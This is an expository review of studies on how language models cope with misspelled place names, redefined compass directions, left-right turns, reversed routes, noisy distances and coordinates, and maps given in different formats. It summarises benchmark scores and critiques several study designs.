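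None of these studies measures how a misspelled place name affects a planned route. The mixed scheme in GRAIN comes closest, but its garbled labels, such as "0x9A_err", are the places' actual names on the map. A misspelled name doesn't appear on the map, so the model has to decide which place it stands for. The typos that lowered GPT-5's scores in Romanou and colleagues' study were in multiple-choice questions, which usually had plenty of other text to make the meaning clear.

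Shared names are a problem even when they are spelled correctly. For example, there is a Sydney in Canada as well as in Australia. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, by Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026), uses several collections of text in which people have marked place names and their locations. In one collection of news articles, 352 of about 1,000 marked names are shared with another place. In a collection of local newspaper stories, about 1,000 of 5,000 are. These rates are not typical, because researchers built several such collections specifically to study ambiguous names. But the local newspapers show how the problem arises, because their readers already know which town a story is about.

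Horde-Vo and colleagues tested whether five text encoders could match a name to the right entry in a gazetteer, a directory of places and their locations. A text encoder turns a passage into a list of numbers so that a computer can search for passages with similar meanings. It is not a chatbot, but search systems often use one to find candidates for a larger model to reason about. If the encoder misses the right place, the larger model may never receive it.

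The encoders often made very large errors when they could choose any of about 51,000 places. In one example, a search for descriptions of Australia returned Austria and the New Zealand city of Nelson among the top ten results, but not New South Wales or Tasmania. Austria presumably appeared because its name looks similar, and a misspelling might cause the same kind of matching error.

The researchers then made the search go through the gazetteer from larger regions to the smaller ones inside them. This improved its ability to find the right part of the world, but did little to help it find the exact place. In navigation, it would help avoid sending someone to the wrong Sydney, but would not help choose between two streets with the same name in one city.

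Some place names aren't in any gazetteer (a directory of place names). Fernando, Ranathunga and colleagues (2026), in *Georeferencing Non-Gazetteered Place Names using Biological Specimen Records*, looked for such names in the notes of plant collectors in New Zealand. From 13,746 descriptions of where collectors found plants, they extracted 520 names that matched nothing in three gazetteers. Some could have been misspellings of known places, since a simple search can't tell a misspelled name from a missing one. Others were old or local names, such as "Cabstand", a road junction near the town of Akaroa.

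Other information can still reveal where a missing place is. One collector found a plant "north of Cabstand" at 43.7949 degrees south, and another found one "southeast of Cabstand" at 43.8039 degrees south. Cabstand, a junction, must therefore lie between those latitudes, in a strip about 1 km wide. A third plant, found "near Cabstand", was inside the strip.

Fernando and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions and coordinates and asked it to work out the locations. On a set of test names with known locations, half of its answers were within 1.80 km of the right place, and 31% were within 1 km. A statistical method that combined the same kinds of clue did somewhat better, with half of its answers within 1.43 km and 36% within 1 km.

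The language model was therefore using the clues, but not precisely enough to give street directions. An error of 1.8 km is small on a map of New Zealand, but in the toy town it is nearly the distance from the School to the Mill.

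## Swapping, rotating and reversing directions

A prompt can give a direction word a new meaning, just as it can with a place name. But in most of the text that models learn from, east is to the right, and this usual meaning can interfere with the new one, as happens when real place names appear in the wrong positions. Mistakes about directions are also serious. In Xia and colleagues' invented city, reversed headings left the model furthest from its destination.

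### A compass with new rules

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of 11 kinds of task, such as addition and chess. In their spatial task, the model is given a description of a room with three objects, each in a different compass direction, and has to give the objects' coordinates. Each direction is defined as a step on a grid, and under the usual rule a step east is (1, 0) and a step north is (0, −1). Going north reduces the second number because many graphics programs count downwards from the top of the screen.

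Suppose the centre of the room is at (10, 10), with a bed 5 steps to the north, a desk 5 steps to the east and a lamp 5 steps to the south. The correct coordinates depend on the rule:

| Rule | Bed (north) | Desk (east) | Lamp (south) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | (10, 5) | (15, 10) | (10, 15) |
| East and west swapped | (10, 5) | (5, 10) | (10, 15) |
| Rotated by 90° | (15, 10) | (10, 15) | (5, 10) |

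The arithmetic is equally easy in every row, so a model that works from the stated rule should do equally well on all of them.

Wu and colleagues used 100 rooms and gave credit only if all three objects were in the right place. They also checked whether the models understood the rule by having them state which step each direction stood for. The table shows the results for GPT-4 (March 2023 version) and PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, when the prompt told them to think step by step.

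| Rule | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 98% | 84% |
| North and south swapped | 71% | 95% |
| East and west swapped | 23% | 80% |
| Rotated by 90° | 24% | 38% |
| Rotated by 180° | 9% | 91% |
| Rotated by 270° | 13% | 38% |
| Directions shuffled at random | 13% | 54% |

GPT-4 passed the check every time, so it could state the altered rule, but it usually failed to apply it. On three of the altered rules, it scored below the roughly 17% expected from random guessing.

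The scores for individual objects suggest that GPT-4 often used the ordinary compass directions instead of the altered ones. Each room uses three of the four directions, so on average half of its objects are to the north or south. A model that ignored the swap of east and west would still place that half correctly, but would never get a whole room right. If GPT-4 had applied the new rule in 23% of the rooms and ignored it in the rest, it would have placed 0.23 + 0.77 × 0.5, or about 62%, of the objects correctly, compared with the actual 57%. With the 180° rotation, however, ignoring the rule would misplace every object. GPT-4 placed 36% of the objects correctly but got only 9% of the rooms right, so it must often have mixed the old and new rules in the same room.

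Thinking step by step widened the gap between GPT-4's two scores. Its score under the usual rule rose from 79% to 98%, while its score with shuffled directions fell from 34% to 13%.

Swapping north and south caused the smallest drop in performance. Wu and colleagues suggest that this rule was already familiar, because vertical coordinates increase upwards in some plotting programs, as they do on graphs in school mathematics.

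PaLM 2 is a partial exception. It did well with both swaps and the 180° rotation, which keep north and south on the vertical axis. It did much worse with the 90° and 270° rotations, which put them on the horizontal axis. It stated the rule for the 270° rotation correctly only 59% of the time, so some of its errors there came from getting the rule itself wrong.

People might also struggle with altered compass directions, at least when hurried. Wu and colleagues accept this but expect people would manage with enough time. The models in this test are now more than three years old, so the scores are mainly useful as a historical record.

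### Which way is the lake?

Language models also have trouble with ordinary compass directions. An example is the question of which way the water is from someone walking south on a lake's east shore. The answer is west, regardless of which way the person is walking.

Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, turned this question into a large test. They wrote six templates:

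- A person walks along the shore of a lake. Where is the lake?
- The same person turns round and heads back. Where is the lake?
- A person walks along one side of a park. Where is the bandstand in the centre?
- A person walks along one side of a road. Where is the road?
- A person walks along the shore of an island. Where is the sea?
- The same person turns round and heads back. Where is the sea?

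Each of the six templates has versions for eight directions of travel, two possible sides for each direction, ten means of travel and six grammatical persons, such as "I am" and "she is". That makes 6 × 8 × 2 × 10 × 6 = 5,760 questions.

Changing who is travelling or how they travel doesn't change the meaning, since the lake is in the same place whether she cycles or they jog. Reversing the direction of travel doesn't change the answer either, although it would if the answer were left or right. Replacing the lake with an island does change the meaning, because the sea is on the opposite side of the shore from where the lake was.

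Of the eight models in the 2024 test, GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) scored highest, with 59.5%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored lowest, with 25%. Guessing among the eight directions would score 12.5%. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited* (Cohn and Blackwell, July 2025) reports results for 28 models. OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) came first with 92%, and OLMo 2, a small open model, came last with 16%.

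The means of travel affected some scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best with walking and hiking, and worst with unicycling, racing and driving. It was also less accurate with "she is" than with "he is". The 2024 paper found little difference between means of travel, and in 2025 the strongest models scored fairly evenly across means of travel and pronouns. Each means of travel has 576 questions, so chance could explain a gap of a point or two. The effect is real for some weaker models, but the results do not show that every model is sensitive to such details.

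Almost every model did worse on directions such as north-east than on the four main directions. The logic is the same, but the model has to get both parts of the answer right. For example, a person walking north-east along the south-east shore of a lake has the lake to the north-west. The o1 model also generated more hidden reasoning text for these questions. Cohn and Blackwell suggest that the compound words may be confusing, and propose repeating the test in languages such as Finnish and Estonian, where these directions have names of their own. A model that still did poorly in those languages would probably have trouble with the geometry as well as the words.

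Scores were lowest by far on the road questions. The model is told which way the road runs, for example from east to west, and is then asked in which direction the road is. The expected answer is the direction from the walker to the road, but a reader could easily take the question to be about the way the road runs. GPT-4.5 (a preview version from February 2025) got every road question wrong and every other question right. In 91% of its wrong answers, it gave a direction along the road. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge the ambiguity but doubt that it fully explains the low scores. They also suspect that GPT-4.5 had been trained on their questions.

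The best model, o1, scored 55% on the ambiguous road questions. These make up a sixth of the test, so they lowered its overall score by 7.5 percentage points. It lost only about 8 points in total, so it answered about 99% of the other questions correctly. For o1, nearly all of the evidence for the 2025 paper's conclusion that no model is completely reliable about compass directions therefore comes from one badly worded template.

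### A rule that works for lakes but not for islands

A model can also get most of these questions right without considering where anything is, by naming the side opposite the walker's. If the walker is on the east side, it can answer "west". This gives the right answer for the lake, the park and the road, even when the walker turns round. It fails only for the island, where the sea is east of the east shore.

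*Can Small Language Models Be Fine-Tuned to Reliably Reason about Cardinal Directions?* (Andreakis, Blackwell and colleagues, 2026) showed that Gemma 3 1B, a small open model with a billion parameters, learns this rule when fine-tuned. Before fine-tuning, it scored 4.38% on the whole test, worse than guessing, mostly because it repeated a direction from the question.

They then trained it on the first lake template alone and tested it on the other five. It got about 98% of the lake, park and road questions right, but gave the exact opposite of the right answer to every island question.

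The score of zero on the island template is strong evidence of a shortcut. A model that was only confused by islands would guess, and some of its guesses would be right. Being wrong every time, and always by 180 degrees, requires a consistent rule. The same rule produces the near-perfect scores on the other templates, so those scores are not evidence of understanding.

In every training question, the lake was on the opposite side from the shore, so "flip the side" and "work out where the lake is" always led to the same answer. Flipping the side was therefore enough in training, and only an example where the two methods gave different answers could have revealed that the model's rule was incomplete.

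Adding such examples helped, but not everywhere. When Andreakis and colleagues trained the model on the lake, park and island templates in which the walker doesn't turn round, it scored 75% on islands where the walker does, but its score on the road questions fell to 13.96%. It had learned that flipping was sometimes wrong and misapplied that to the road. When they trained it on every template except the road, it got all the road questions right.

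Irrelevant words did not lower the model's accuracy, even when they were absent from its training. It scored 100% on questions about unicycling and perambulating after training that included neither word, and did equally well when "she is" was new. But when the researchers removed north-east and south-west from the training prompts, the model scored only 33.33% on the held-out questions.

The model eventually answered all 5,760 questions correctly after training on many differently worded scenes, such as someone walking along the border of San Marino, with questions about both San Marino and Italy. Three other small models also reached 100% with this training. But the last version before the perfect one still made five mistakes, all about people unicycling south-east along the south-west side of a road, so its skill evidently still depended on the wording.

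It did not transfer to other tasks, either. Versions trained on the original templates scored between 12.7% and 14.9% on StepGame, a test that involves combining several directions, compared with 14.2% for the untrained model. Andreakis and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact scores could vary if the training were repeated, but chance is unlikely to explain why hundreds of island answers were all exactly backwards.

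### Left and right from a changing heading

Left and right change when a traveller turns, but compass directions don't. A traveller who starts at the School facing north can reach the Harbour by turning right and going 3 km, then turning left and going 2 km. After the right turn they face east, so their left is north. A reader who forgets the turn and treats left as west will end up 1 km east of the School, still on the road to the Market.

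*Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) tested models on both ways of reading directions. In the fixed version, "left" always means the left side of the grid. In the turning version, the traveller faces the way they last moved, and "left" depends on that heading. The models received the coordinates of the points along a trip and had to write the directions. A third version replaced the coordinates with compass directions, such as "west 2, north 3", which the models had to convert into the equivalent left and right turns.

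| Model | Fixed left and right | Turning left and right | Compass words to turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 67% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each score is based on 100 trips, and a trip counts only if every step is correct. Qwen2.5-72B got a perfect score when the directions were fixed, so it could clearly read the grid, but its score fell by more than half when it had to keep track of the heading. GPT-4o did much better with compass words than with coordinates, which suggests that it had more trouble combining turns with coordinates than with the turns alone.

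The models made more mistakes on longer trips. In a related task, they received turning directions and had to give the final coordinates. GPT-4o got every one-step trip right, but 72% of two-step trips, 68% of three-step trips and 44% of four-step trips. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 100%, 56%, 28% and 12%. Every trip starts facing up the grid, so the fixed and turning versions of a one-step trip have the same answer. The perfect scores on one-step trips therefore do not show whether a model can keep track of turns.

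If each extra step had the same 56% chance of success, Qwen2.5-72B would get 31% (0.56²) of three-step trips and 18% (0.56³) of four-step trips right. It did slightly worse. A long list of turns is therefore risky even for a model that handles a single turn fairly well.

The models often made these errors by working out the new heading correctly in their written reasoning and then using the original one in the next step. In one example, GPT-4o was facing west on the grid and had to turn right, which should have left it facing north. It correctly described the turn as 90 degrees clockwise but concluded that it was facing east, which is what "right" means in the fixed version. In 2023, GPT-4 had similarly stated the altered compass correctly and then failed to use it.

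Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did not have this problem, and it solved harder versions with longer trips, fractional distances and turns that were not aligned with the grid. Sidhu and Hockenmaier then gave it a task that combined turning directions with a question about the relative position of two block structures. Its answers overlapped with the correct ones by only 62%, partly because it confused similar shapes and mixed up front and back. By early 2026, at least one leading model could reliably keep track of its heading when that was the whole task. This does not show that it could use a redefined compass, since descriptions of left and right turns are far more common in its training text than descriptions of maps on which north points right.

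### Retracing a whole route

Going back the way one came is a harder test of direction, because the order of the steps and the turns both have to change. Suppose a traveller goes from the Mill to the Station by these directions:

1. Head south for 2 km.
2. Turn left and continue for 3 km.
3. Turn right and continue for 1 km.

The way back is:

1. Head north for 1 km.
2. Turn left and continue for 3 km.
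3. Turn right and continue for 2 km.

The return route reverses the order of the distances and turns, and swaps left and right. The first step needs a new compass direction, the opposite of the traveller's final heading on the way out. The turns also have to move to different lines. On the way out, the right turn comes just before the 1 km leg, but on the way back the traveller reaches that corner after walking the 1 km. Reading the lines from bottom to top and flipping each direction gives "turn left for 1 km, turn right for 3 km, head north for 2 km". That list doesn't give a starting direction, and a traveller who guessed north would then turn east instead of west.

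*TurnBack* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can reverse directions, using 36,000 walking routes, 3,000 in each of 12 cities, including Toronto, London, Tokyo and Cairo. The routes were sorted into three equal groups by difficulty. The easy ones averaged 925 metres and 4.6 turns, and the hard ones averaged 2,032 metres and 13.2 turns. The models received the directions for each route and the coordinates of its starting point, and had to write directions for the return journey. A program then drew the resulting route on a real street map.

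The main score is the return rate, the share of routes that end within 20 metres of the original starting point. A similarity score, from 0 to 100, compares the shape, length and position of the return route with those of the original. It gives some credit to a route that follows most of the right streets but misses the end.

| Model | Return rate, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.46% | 7.63% | 0.57% |
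| o3 | 12.25% | 5.16% | 0.57% |
| GPT-4o | 6.34% | 2.93% | 0.21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.06% | 1.82% | 0.49% |

Of the models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest return rate on the easy routes and Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest. Every model got back on fewer than 1% of the hard routes. Some answers failed immediately because they left out the initial compass direction. Luo and colleagues attribute the low scores to basic weaknesses in how language models represent space, such as splitting a coordinate into several unrelated pieces of text.

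But the prompt may have caused part of the problem. In it, the researchers told the models not to simply invert the steps, but to create logical return directions based on an understanding of the route. They regard swapping "left" for "right" as a superficial method that avoids spatial reasoning. Yet they also define the ideal return route as the original one backwards, and carefully inverting the directions produces that route. A model that followed the instruction would have to give up the most reliable method and rely on its memory of the city's streets.

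Real directions are harder to invert than the toy ones. "Keep left" at a fork has no exact opposite, because the two branches merge on the way back. One example route in the prompt has 14 steps, including one of 2.1 metres. The drawing program also makes mistakes, but it reproduced between 90% and 96% of the original routes in the three cities where the researchers checked it, so its mistakes can't explain return rates this low. A useful baseline would be a short program that inverts the directions mechanically. If its directions led back to the start on most of the easy routes, the models' scores would reflect the ban on inversion as well as any weakness in spatial reasoning.

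Luo and colleagues also added a picture of a street map to the prompt. They tested GPT-4o on 200 easy routes in Toronto and kept the rules and output format the same. The return rate rose from 6.4% to 43.7%, and the average similarity score rose from 41.06 to 73.08.

They are cautious about the cause. The map may have helped GPT-4o reason about the layout of the streets, or it may have let the model follow the route on the picture without working through the written directions. This caution is justified, because the map not only changed the format but also showed where the streets were, which the model otherwise had to recall or infer from the directions. The result shows that GPT-4o could use a map, but not that it already had the necessary knowledge and only needed a picture to use it.

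The size of the gain is also slightly uncertain. The similarity score without the map, 41.06, is the same as GPT-4o's average for easy routes across all 12 cities. If the researchers took it from the main results instead of measuring it on the 200 Toronto routes, the comparison mixes two sets of routes. Toronto's easy routes average 4.12 turns, the fewest of any city, which could explain a little of the improvement but is very unlikely to explain a rise of 37 percentage points.

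Even with the map, more than half of the return journeys failed, and these were the easiest routes in one of the more regular cities. Moving a street on the map while keeping the written directions the same would help show how GPT-4o was using the map. Its return route should follow the moved street if it was tracing the route on the map, but stay the same if it was using the map only to orient itself and then inverting the written turns.

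## Noise in distances and coordinates

A wrong distance on a map often doesn't affect which route a traveller picks, because the traveller only needs to know which one is shorter, whereas a wrong direction usually takes the traveller off the route.

### When a distance error matters

Suppose the shortest route to a destination is 9 km long and the next shortest is 11 km, a margin of 2 km. If the map understates the longer route by 1 km, that route appears to be 10 km long and the traveller still chooses correctly. If the map understates it by 3 km, it appears to be 8 km long and the traveller takes the wrong route. Under the margin rule, a distance error reverses the choice only if it shifts the difference between the routes by more than the margin.

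Two small errors can together make the longer route look shorter. If the routes are 9 km and 11 km, and the map overstates the first by 1.2 km and understates the second by 1.2 km, the traveller compares 10.2 km with 9.8 km. But an error on a road that both routes use doesn't change which one looks shorter, and neither does a wrong scale. A map that makes every distance 20% too long shows 10.8 km and 13.2 km. This may partly explain why an agent in *FloorPlan-VLN* (2026) did only modestly worse when its floor plan had the wrong scale.

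Random noise in distances can make the longer of two routes appear shorter. If each route's length has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 km, an 11 km route appears shorter than a 9 km route about 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 km, this happens about 24% of the time.

The rule also limits the damage. A traveller who wrongly takes the 11 km route loses 2 km, and only a combined error of more than 2 km could have caused that. A wrong distance in an instruction is worse, because it leaves the traveller in the wrong place. Even so, it did less harm than a wrong road or heading in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*

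Agents that can look around have a further advantage. In *Embodied-Navigator* (2026), the agent picks a point in its camera image and moves there. When random noise changed the distance to that point by an average of 16%, the success rate fell only from 66.2% to 63.4%. For a point 5 metres away, the average error would be 0.8 metres, well within the usual 3-metre threshold for success. The simulator also moved any point in an impassable spot to the nearest free spot, which removed some of the worst errors.

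Models tend to make mistakes when the margin between the best route and the alternatives is narrow. *Spectral Journey* (2025) trained small transformers to find shortest paths, and most of their failures were on maps with many near-optimal paths, such as several five-step paths when the shortest had four steps. A test with wide margins is therefore easier than one with narrow margins, even if the maps are the same size.

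A model can also look robust to distance errors because it ignores distances. Dai and colleagues found that models performed very differently on shortest-path problems with and without road lengths, and suggested that the models might overlook or misread the lengths.

A good test would therefore change a length by amounts smaller and larger than the margin. On the toy map, researchers could lengthen the road from the School to the Market in small steps and check whether the model switches routes at 4 km. A model that does not use the lengths would never switch.

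### Closing a road

Closing a road is the extreme case of lengthening it. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) simulates a closure by multiplying the closed stretch's routing weight by 10,000. On the toy map, the road from the Market to the Harbour would count as 20,000 km long, so the route through the Mill would be much shorter.

The method fails if the closed road is the only way to the destination. Only one road leads to the Station, so closing it should produce the answer "no route". A program that only multiplies the closed road's length would instead return a route of 10,003 km from the School. Early language models had a similar fault. When Agrawal and colleagues gave them grids of one-way streets with no legal route, the models tended to propose one anyway.

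Venkatanarayanan and Isaac (2026), in *MapReason-OSM*, tested closures with better controls. They drew street maps of ten US city centres, labelled the start, the destination and some junctions, and marked the closed road with a red line and an "x". The models saw only the picture and answered with a list of labels, which a program checked against the real street network. The researchers kept only maps on which the closure forced a detour, so a model could not succeed by ignoring it.

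Each score below is a percentage. The first two columns give the share of legal routes, and the third comes from a task that requires comparing distances.

| Model | Ordinary route | Route with a closure | Choosing the best pin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 56 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98 | 57 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 96 | 63 | 19 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94 | 61 | 17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98 | 35 | 18 |

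The two strongest models did slightly worse with closures than two of the smaller ones, but the scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from planning a detour. A model may misread the red mark. The two routing tasks also use different maps and rules, since the ordinary routes include a required stop. In addition, the scoring program fills in the streets between the labels in the answer. If it uses the shortest connection, a model that planned a detour but listed too few junctions would appear to drive through the closure. Writing the same map as text, with and without the closed road, would separate these problems.

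In the pin task, the model chooses the pin with the shortest total road distance to several points. Venkatanarayanan and Isaac required the best pin to beat the second best by at least 5%. If the totals were 1,000 and 1,050 metres, errors of 2.5% in opposite directions would reverse the choice, and judging distances by eye isn't accurate enough to avoid such errors. The researchers also removed every map on which the pin nearest in a straight line was the right answer. We might therefore expect models that cannot add up road distances to score near 20%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. That score probably understates how often these models would choose well on ordinary maps, where the nearest pin is often the best.

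### Shifting a city's coordinates

Noise can also affect the position of a place. In GPSBench, from February 2026, Truong and colleagues gave 14 models a pair of coordinates and asked which city was there. They shifted the coordinates by random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 1,000 metres. The average scores hardly changed:

| Noise | Country correct | Province correct | City correct |
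|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 46.3% | 7.4% |
| 10 m | 79.1% | 51.8% | 5.8% |
| 50 m | 80.1% | 52.1% | 9.3% |
| 100 m | 82.3% | 45.8% | 7.1% |
| 500 m | 82.1% | 49.7% | 7.0% |
| 1,000 m | 81.0% | 48.3% | 7.0% |

Truong and colleagues conclude that the models have general geographic knowledge and do not rely on memorised pairs of coordinates and cities, because noise would have disrupted recall of those pairs. In a second test, which supports this conclusion, they gave the models a city's name and either its latitude or its longitude, and asked for the other. On average, the models came within 0.1 degrees, or about 11 km for latitude, 8.3% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did so 12.4% of the time. A model that had memorised a database of cities would have done far better.

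The results are good evidence against exact memorisation, but they show little about how precise the models' knowledge is. Less than 1% of the land in a square country 500 km across is within 1 km of the border, and about 4% in a square province 100 km across. The shift therefore rarely changes the correct answer, and a model that knows only roughly where a point lies would almost always give the same country and province afterwards, as would a model with a precise map.

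The low scores on the missing-coordinate test count against both a precise map and a memorised database, since a model with either could find the longitude of a named city. The scores fit coarse knowledge best.

The design of the noise test also makes small effects hard to detect. Each city appears at only one noise level, so each row of the table covers different cities. That is probably why the province score is higher with 50 metres of noise than with none. Judging from the individual models' scores, the noise-free row is based on about 175 cities. The average model named only about 13 of them correctly, so noise could not lower the score by much.

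### Noise that would reveal a precise map

The margin rule suggests a better test, with enough noise to change the right answer. One GPSBench question gives the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti, a town in Nigeria. GPT-4.1 answered Akure, a larger city roughly 35 km away, which is a much larger error than a 1 km shift.

Researchers could instead move the point from Emure-Ekiti towards Akure in steps of 5 km and ask the model which of the two is closer. The right answer changes after about 18 km. A model with a precise map would switch at around that distance, whereas one that associates the whole area with its largest city would answer Akure from the start. Using the same towns at every step would avoid comparing different cities. The method would also work for countries and provinces if the starting points were close to a border.

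Coastlines offer many such boundaries. The 2025 blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* describes asking models whether each point on a grid of the world is land or water, then plotting the answers as a map. A reader commented that many of the models drew New Zealand clearly but struggled to separate Madagascar from Africa. The channel between them is about 400 km wide, so these models' maps seem very coarse there.

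Models can be much more precise about famous places. *The World As Large Language Models See It* (2025) repeatedly asked Gemini models for the coordinates of a landmark in Innsbruck. The answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash were typically within about 20 metres of one another, but their average was 316 metres too far north. Averaging more answers would not remove an error like that. Precision on one landmark is weak evidence of precision on a small town, so a test needs places of different sizes in different regions.

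### Adding coordinates to the question

Putting cities' coordinates in the prompt should help if a model's information about their locations is imprecise. Portland, Oregon (45.5°N) is north of Toronto (43.7°N), but people often assume the opposite because Canada is north of the United States. Truong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 22 questions designed to expose this kind of bias, with and without coordinates.

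| Type of bias | Questions | Correct with names only | Correct with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (judging a city by its country) | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Alignment (assuming cities line up along compass directions) | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Proximity | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation | 4 | 0 | 0 |

With coordinates, the hierarchical and alignment biases disappeared, but the proximity and rotation biases remained. The total improvement was only five questions, for one model. Coordinates also helped on a larger set of map questions, including trip planning, but the gain was again small, with GPT-4.1 rising from 50 to 54 correct answers out of 66.

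Truong and colleagues attribute the remaining biases to deeper limits in spatial reasoning. This explanation is hard to reconcile with GPT-4.1's score of 97.5% when it calculated bearings from coordinates in the same benchmark. If the last eight questions offered two choices each, a model that guessed would have a 1 in 256 chance of getting all eight wrong. Either GPT-4.1 was making a consistent mistake or there is a problem with the questions.

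The Portland question shows how such a problem could arise. As printed, it asks whether Toronto is northeast or northwest of Portland, although Toronto is further south. "Northeast" is defensible only because the shortest path over the curved Earth starts at a bearing of about 78 degrees, slightly north of east. Another GPSBench question asks for the direction from a point in Kenya to one in Portugal. Its official answer is west, but the benchmark's own formula for bearings gives 321 degrees, which is closer to north than to west. Questions like this may help explain why GPT-5.1 scored 99.9% on bearings but only 70.7% when it had to choose a compass direction.

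GPT-5.1 also scored 99.9% on distances between coordinates, which corresponds to an average error of 0.1%. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well. The prompt supplies both positions, so the task is mainly arithmetic with a standard formula. It does not require the model to know what is at either position, and GPT-5.1 named the right city for only 12.9% of coordinates. (One of the paper's tables gives 2.5%, apparently because it swaps the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini.)

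Even an accurate straight-line distance does not give the length of a road. On the toy map, the straight-line distances from the School to the Harbour add up to 5 km through either the Market (3 + 2) or the Mill (2 + 3). The road from the Mill bends, which adds a kilometre and makes the Market route shorter, but the coordinates of the five places do not show this bend.

A prompt that includes the roads avoids this problem. Truong, Lau and Qi (2025), in *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, gave models the road network around a gap in a real GPS track and asked them to fill the gap. GPT-4.1 scored 63.3 out of 100 for how closely its route matched the real one, compared with 65.0 for Google Maps. On short gaps, a straight line scored 65.7, close to GPT-4.1's 68.4, so scores on those gaps are weak evidence of map reading. On long gaps, the straight line scored 25.0 and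 GPT-4.1 scored 58.1. A model could outscore Google Maps on this task, because people on a walk or a hike often don't take the most efficient route.

The opposite experiment, which removes the names and leaves only the coordinates, shows how much newer models depend on names. In *TransitLM*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models for public transport routes in four Chinese cities without giving them a map. They checked whether the first and last stations were close enough to the start and destination, with limits of 3 km on foot, 5 km by bicycle and 10 km by taxi.

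| Model | Stations near enough, with names and coordinates | With coordinates only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 60.5% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.9% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on local routes | 98.5% | 98.3% |

These figures cover only the answers in which the stations formed a connected route, so each is based on a different set of trips. But the drops for GPT-5.4 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are probably too large to be explained by this difference. Without names, these models could rarely locate a station to within even several kilometres. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually could, so its location estimates for these cities are usable at that scale, but the share of its routes that exactly matched the reference route fell from 40.2% to 17.7%. The small Qwen model, which Guo and colleagues had trained on millions of trips in the same cities, still matched 70.4%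 of the routes exactly without names, compared with 71.0% with them.

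## The same map in another format, with extra or contradictory statements

Researchers can present the same map as a list, a paragraph, a grid of characters or a picture without changing the correct route. They can also keep the original facts and add others, some harmless and some that contradict the rest.

### One maze written two ways

Here is a small maze as a list of connections. Each pair of numbers gives a square's row and column, counting from the top left. The start is (1,1) and the exit is (3,3).

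- (1,1) to (1,2)
- (1,2) to (2,2)
- (2,2) to (3,2)
- (3,2) to (3,1)
- (3,2) to (3,3)

Here is the same maze as a character grid, where S is the start, E is the exit, a dot is an open square and # is a wall:

```
S . #
# . #
. . E
```

The route is right, down, down, right in both versions, since switching formats doesn't change the map's meaning. A model that turns either version into the same layout and plans its route from that layout should score equally well on both, provided it can read both formats.

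But the grid is harder to read. The list states every connection, whereas in the grid the model has to infer connections from positions. It also receives the grid as one continuous string of text. Even without the spaces, the square below (2,2) comes four characters later, after a wall, a line break and another square, and the gap is larger in a wider maze.

*Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on both formats, using 50 mazes of each size. The table shows results for prompts that told the model to reason step by step. Each cell gives the percentage of mazes solved from the list, then from the grid.

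| Model | 5 × 5 | 6 × 6 | 7 × 7 | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86 / 34 | 78 / 28 | 80 / 16 | 52 / 16 | 42 / 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 / 26 | 74 / 34 | 60 / 8 | 26 / 14 | 24 / 14 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 74 / 30 | 68 / 26 | 40 / 14 | 28 / 14 | 24 / 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30 / 32 | 28 / 28 | 24 / 16 | 14 / 18 | 8 / 12 |

On the three smaller sizes, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% to 86% of the mazes from lists but 16% to 34% from grids. (The paper's abstract gives the range for lists as 80% to 86%, which leaves out the 6 × 6 mazes.) Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat also did much worse with grids, while GPT-5-mini did about equally badly with both.

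The gap also depends on whether the prompt asks for reasoning. When it did not, Gemini solved 8% of the 5 × 5 mazes from lists and 34% from grids. Asking for reasoning raised the list score to 86% and left the grid score unchanged.

Li and colleagues conclude that the models do not build robust spatial world models and instead reason in ways that suit one format.

### Reading the grid or planning the route?

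A model could score low on grid maps because it misreads the walls or because it plans poorly. To tell which, researchers could ask the model to convert the grid into a list of connections, then check that list themselves before asking for a route.

The way the grids show walls may also have kept the grid scores low. The four models differ widely on 5 × 5 lists, from 30% to 86%, but all score between 26% and 34% on 5 × 5 grids. In the study's sample list for a 5 × 5 maze, all 25 squares are open and the walls run between them. A grid with one character per square has no room for such walls, so it would need extra rows and columns, making it at least 9 × 9 characters. A route of eight moves would then cover 16 characters, and a model that counted characters instead of squares would give the wrong coordinates. The study does not explain how its grids represent these walls.

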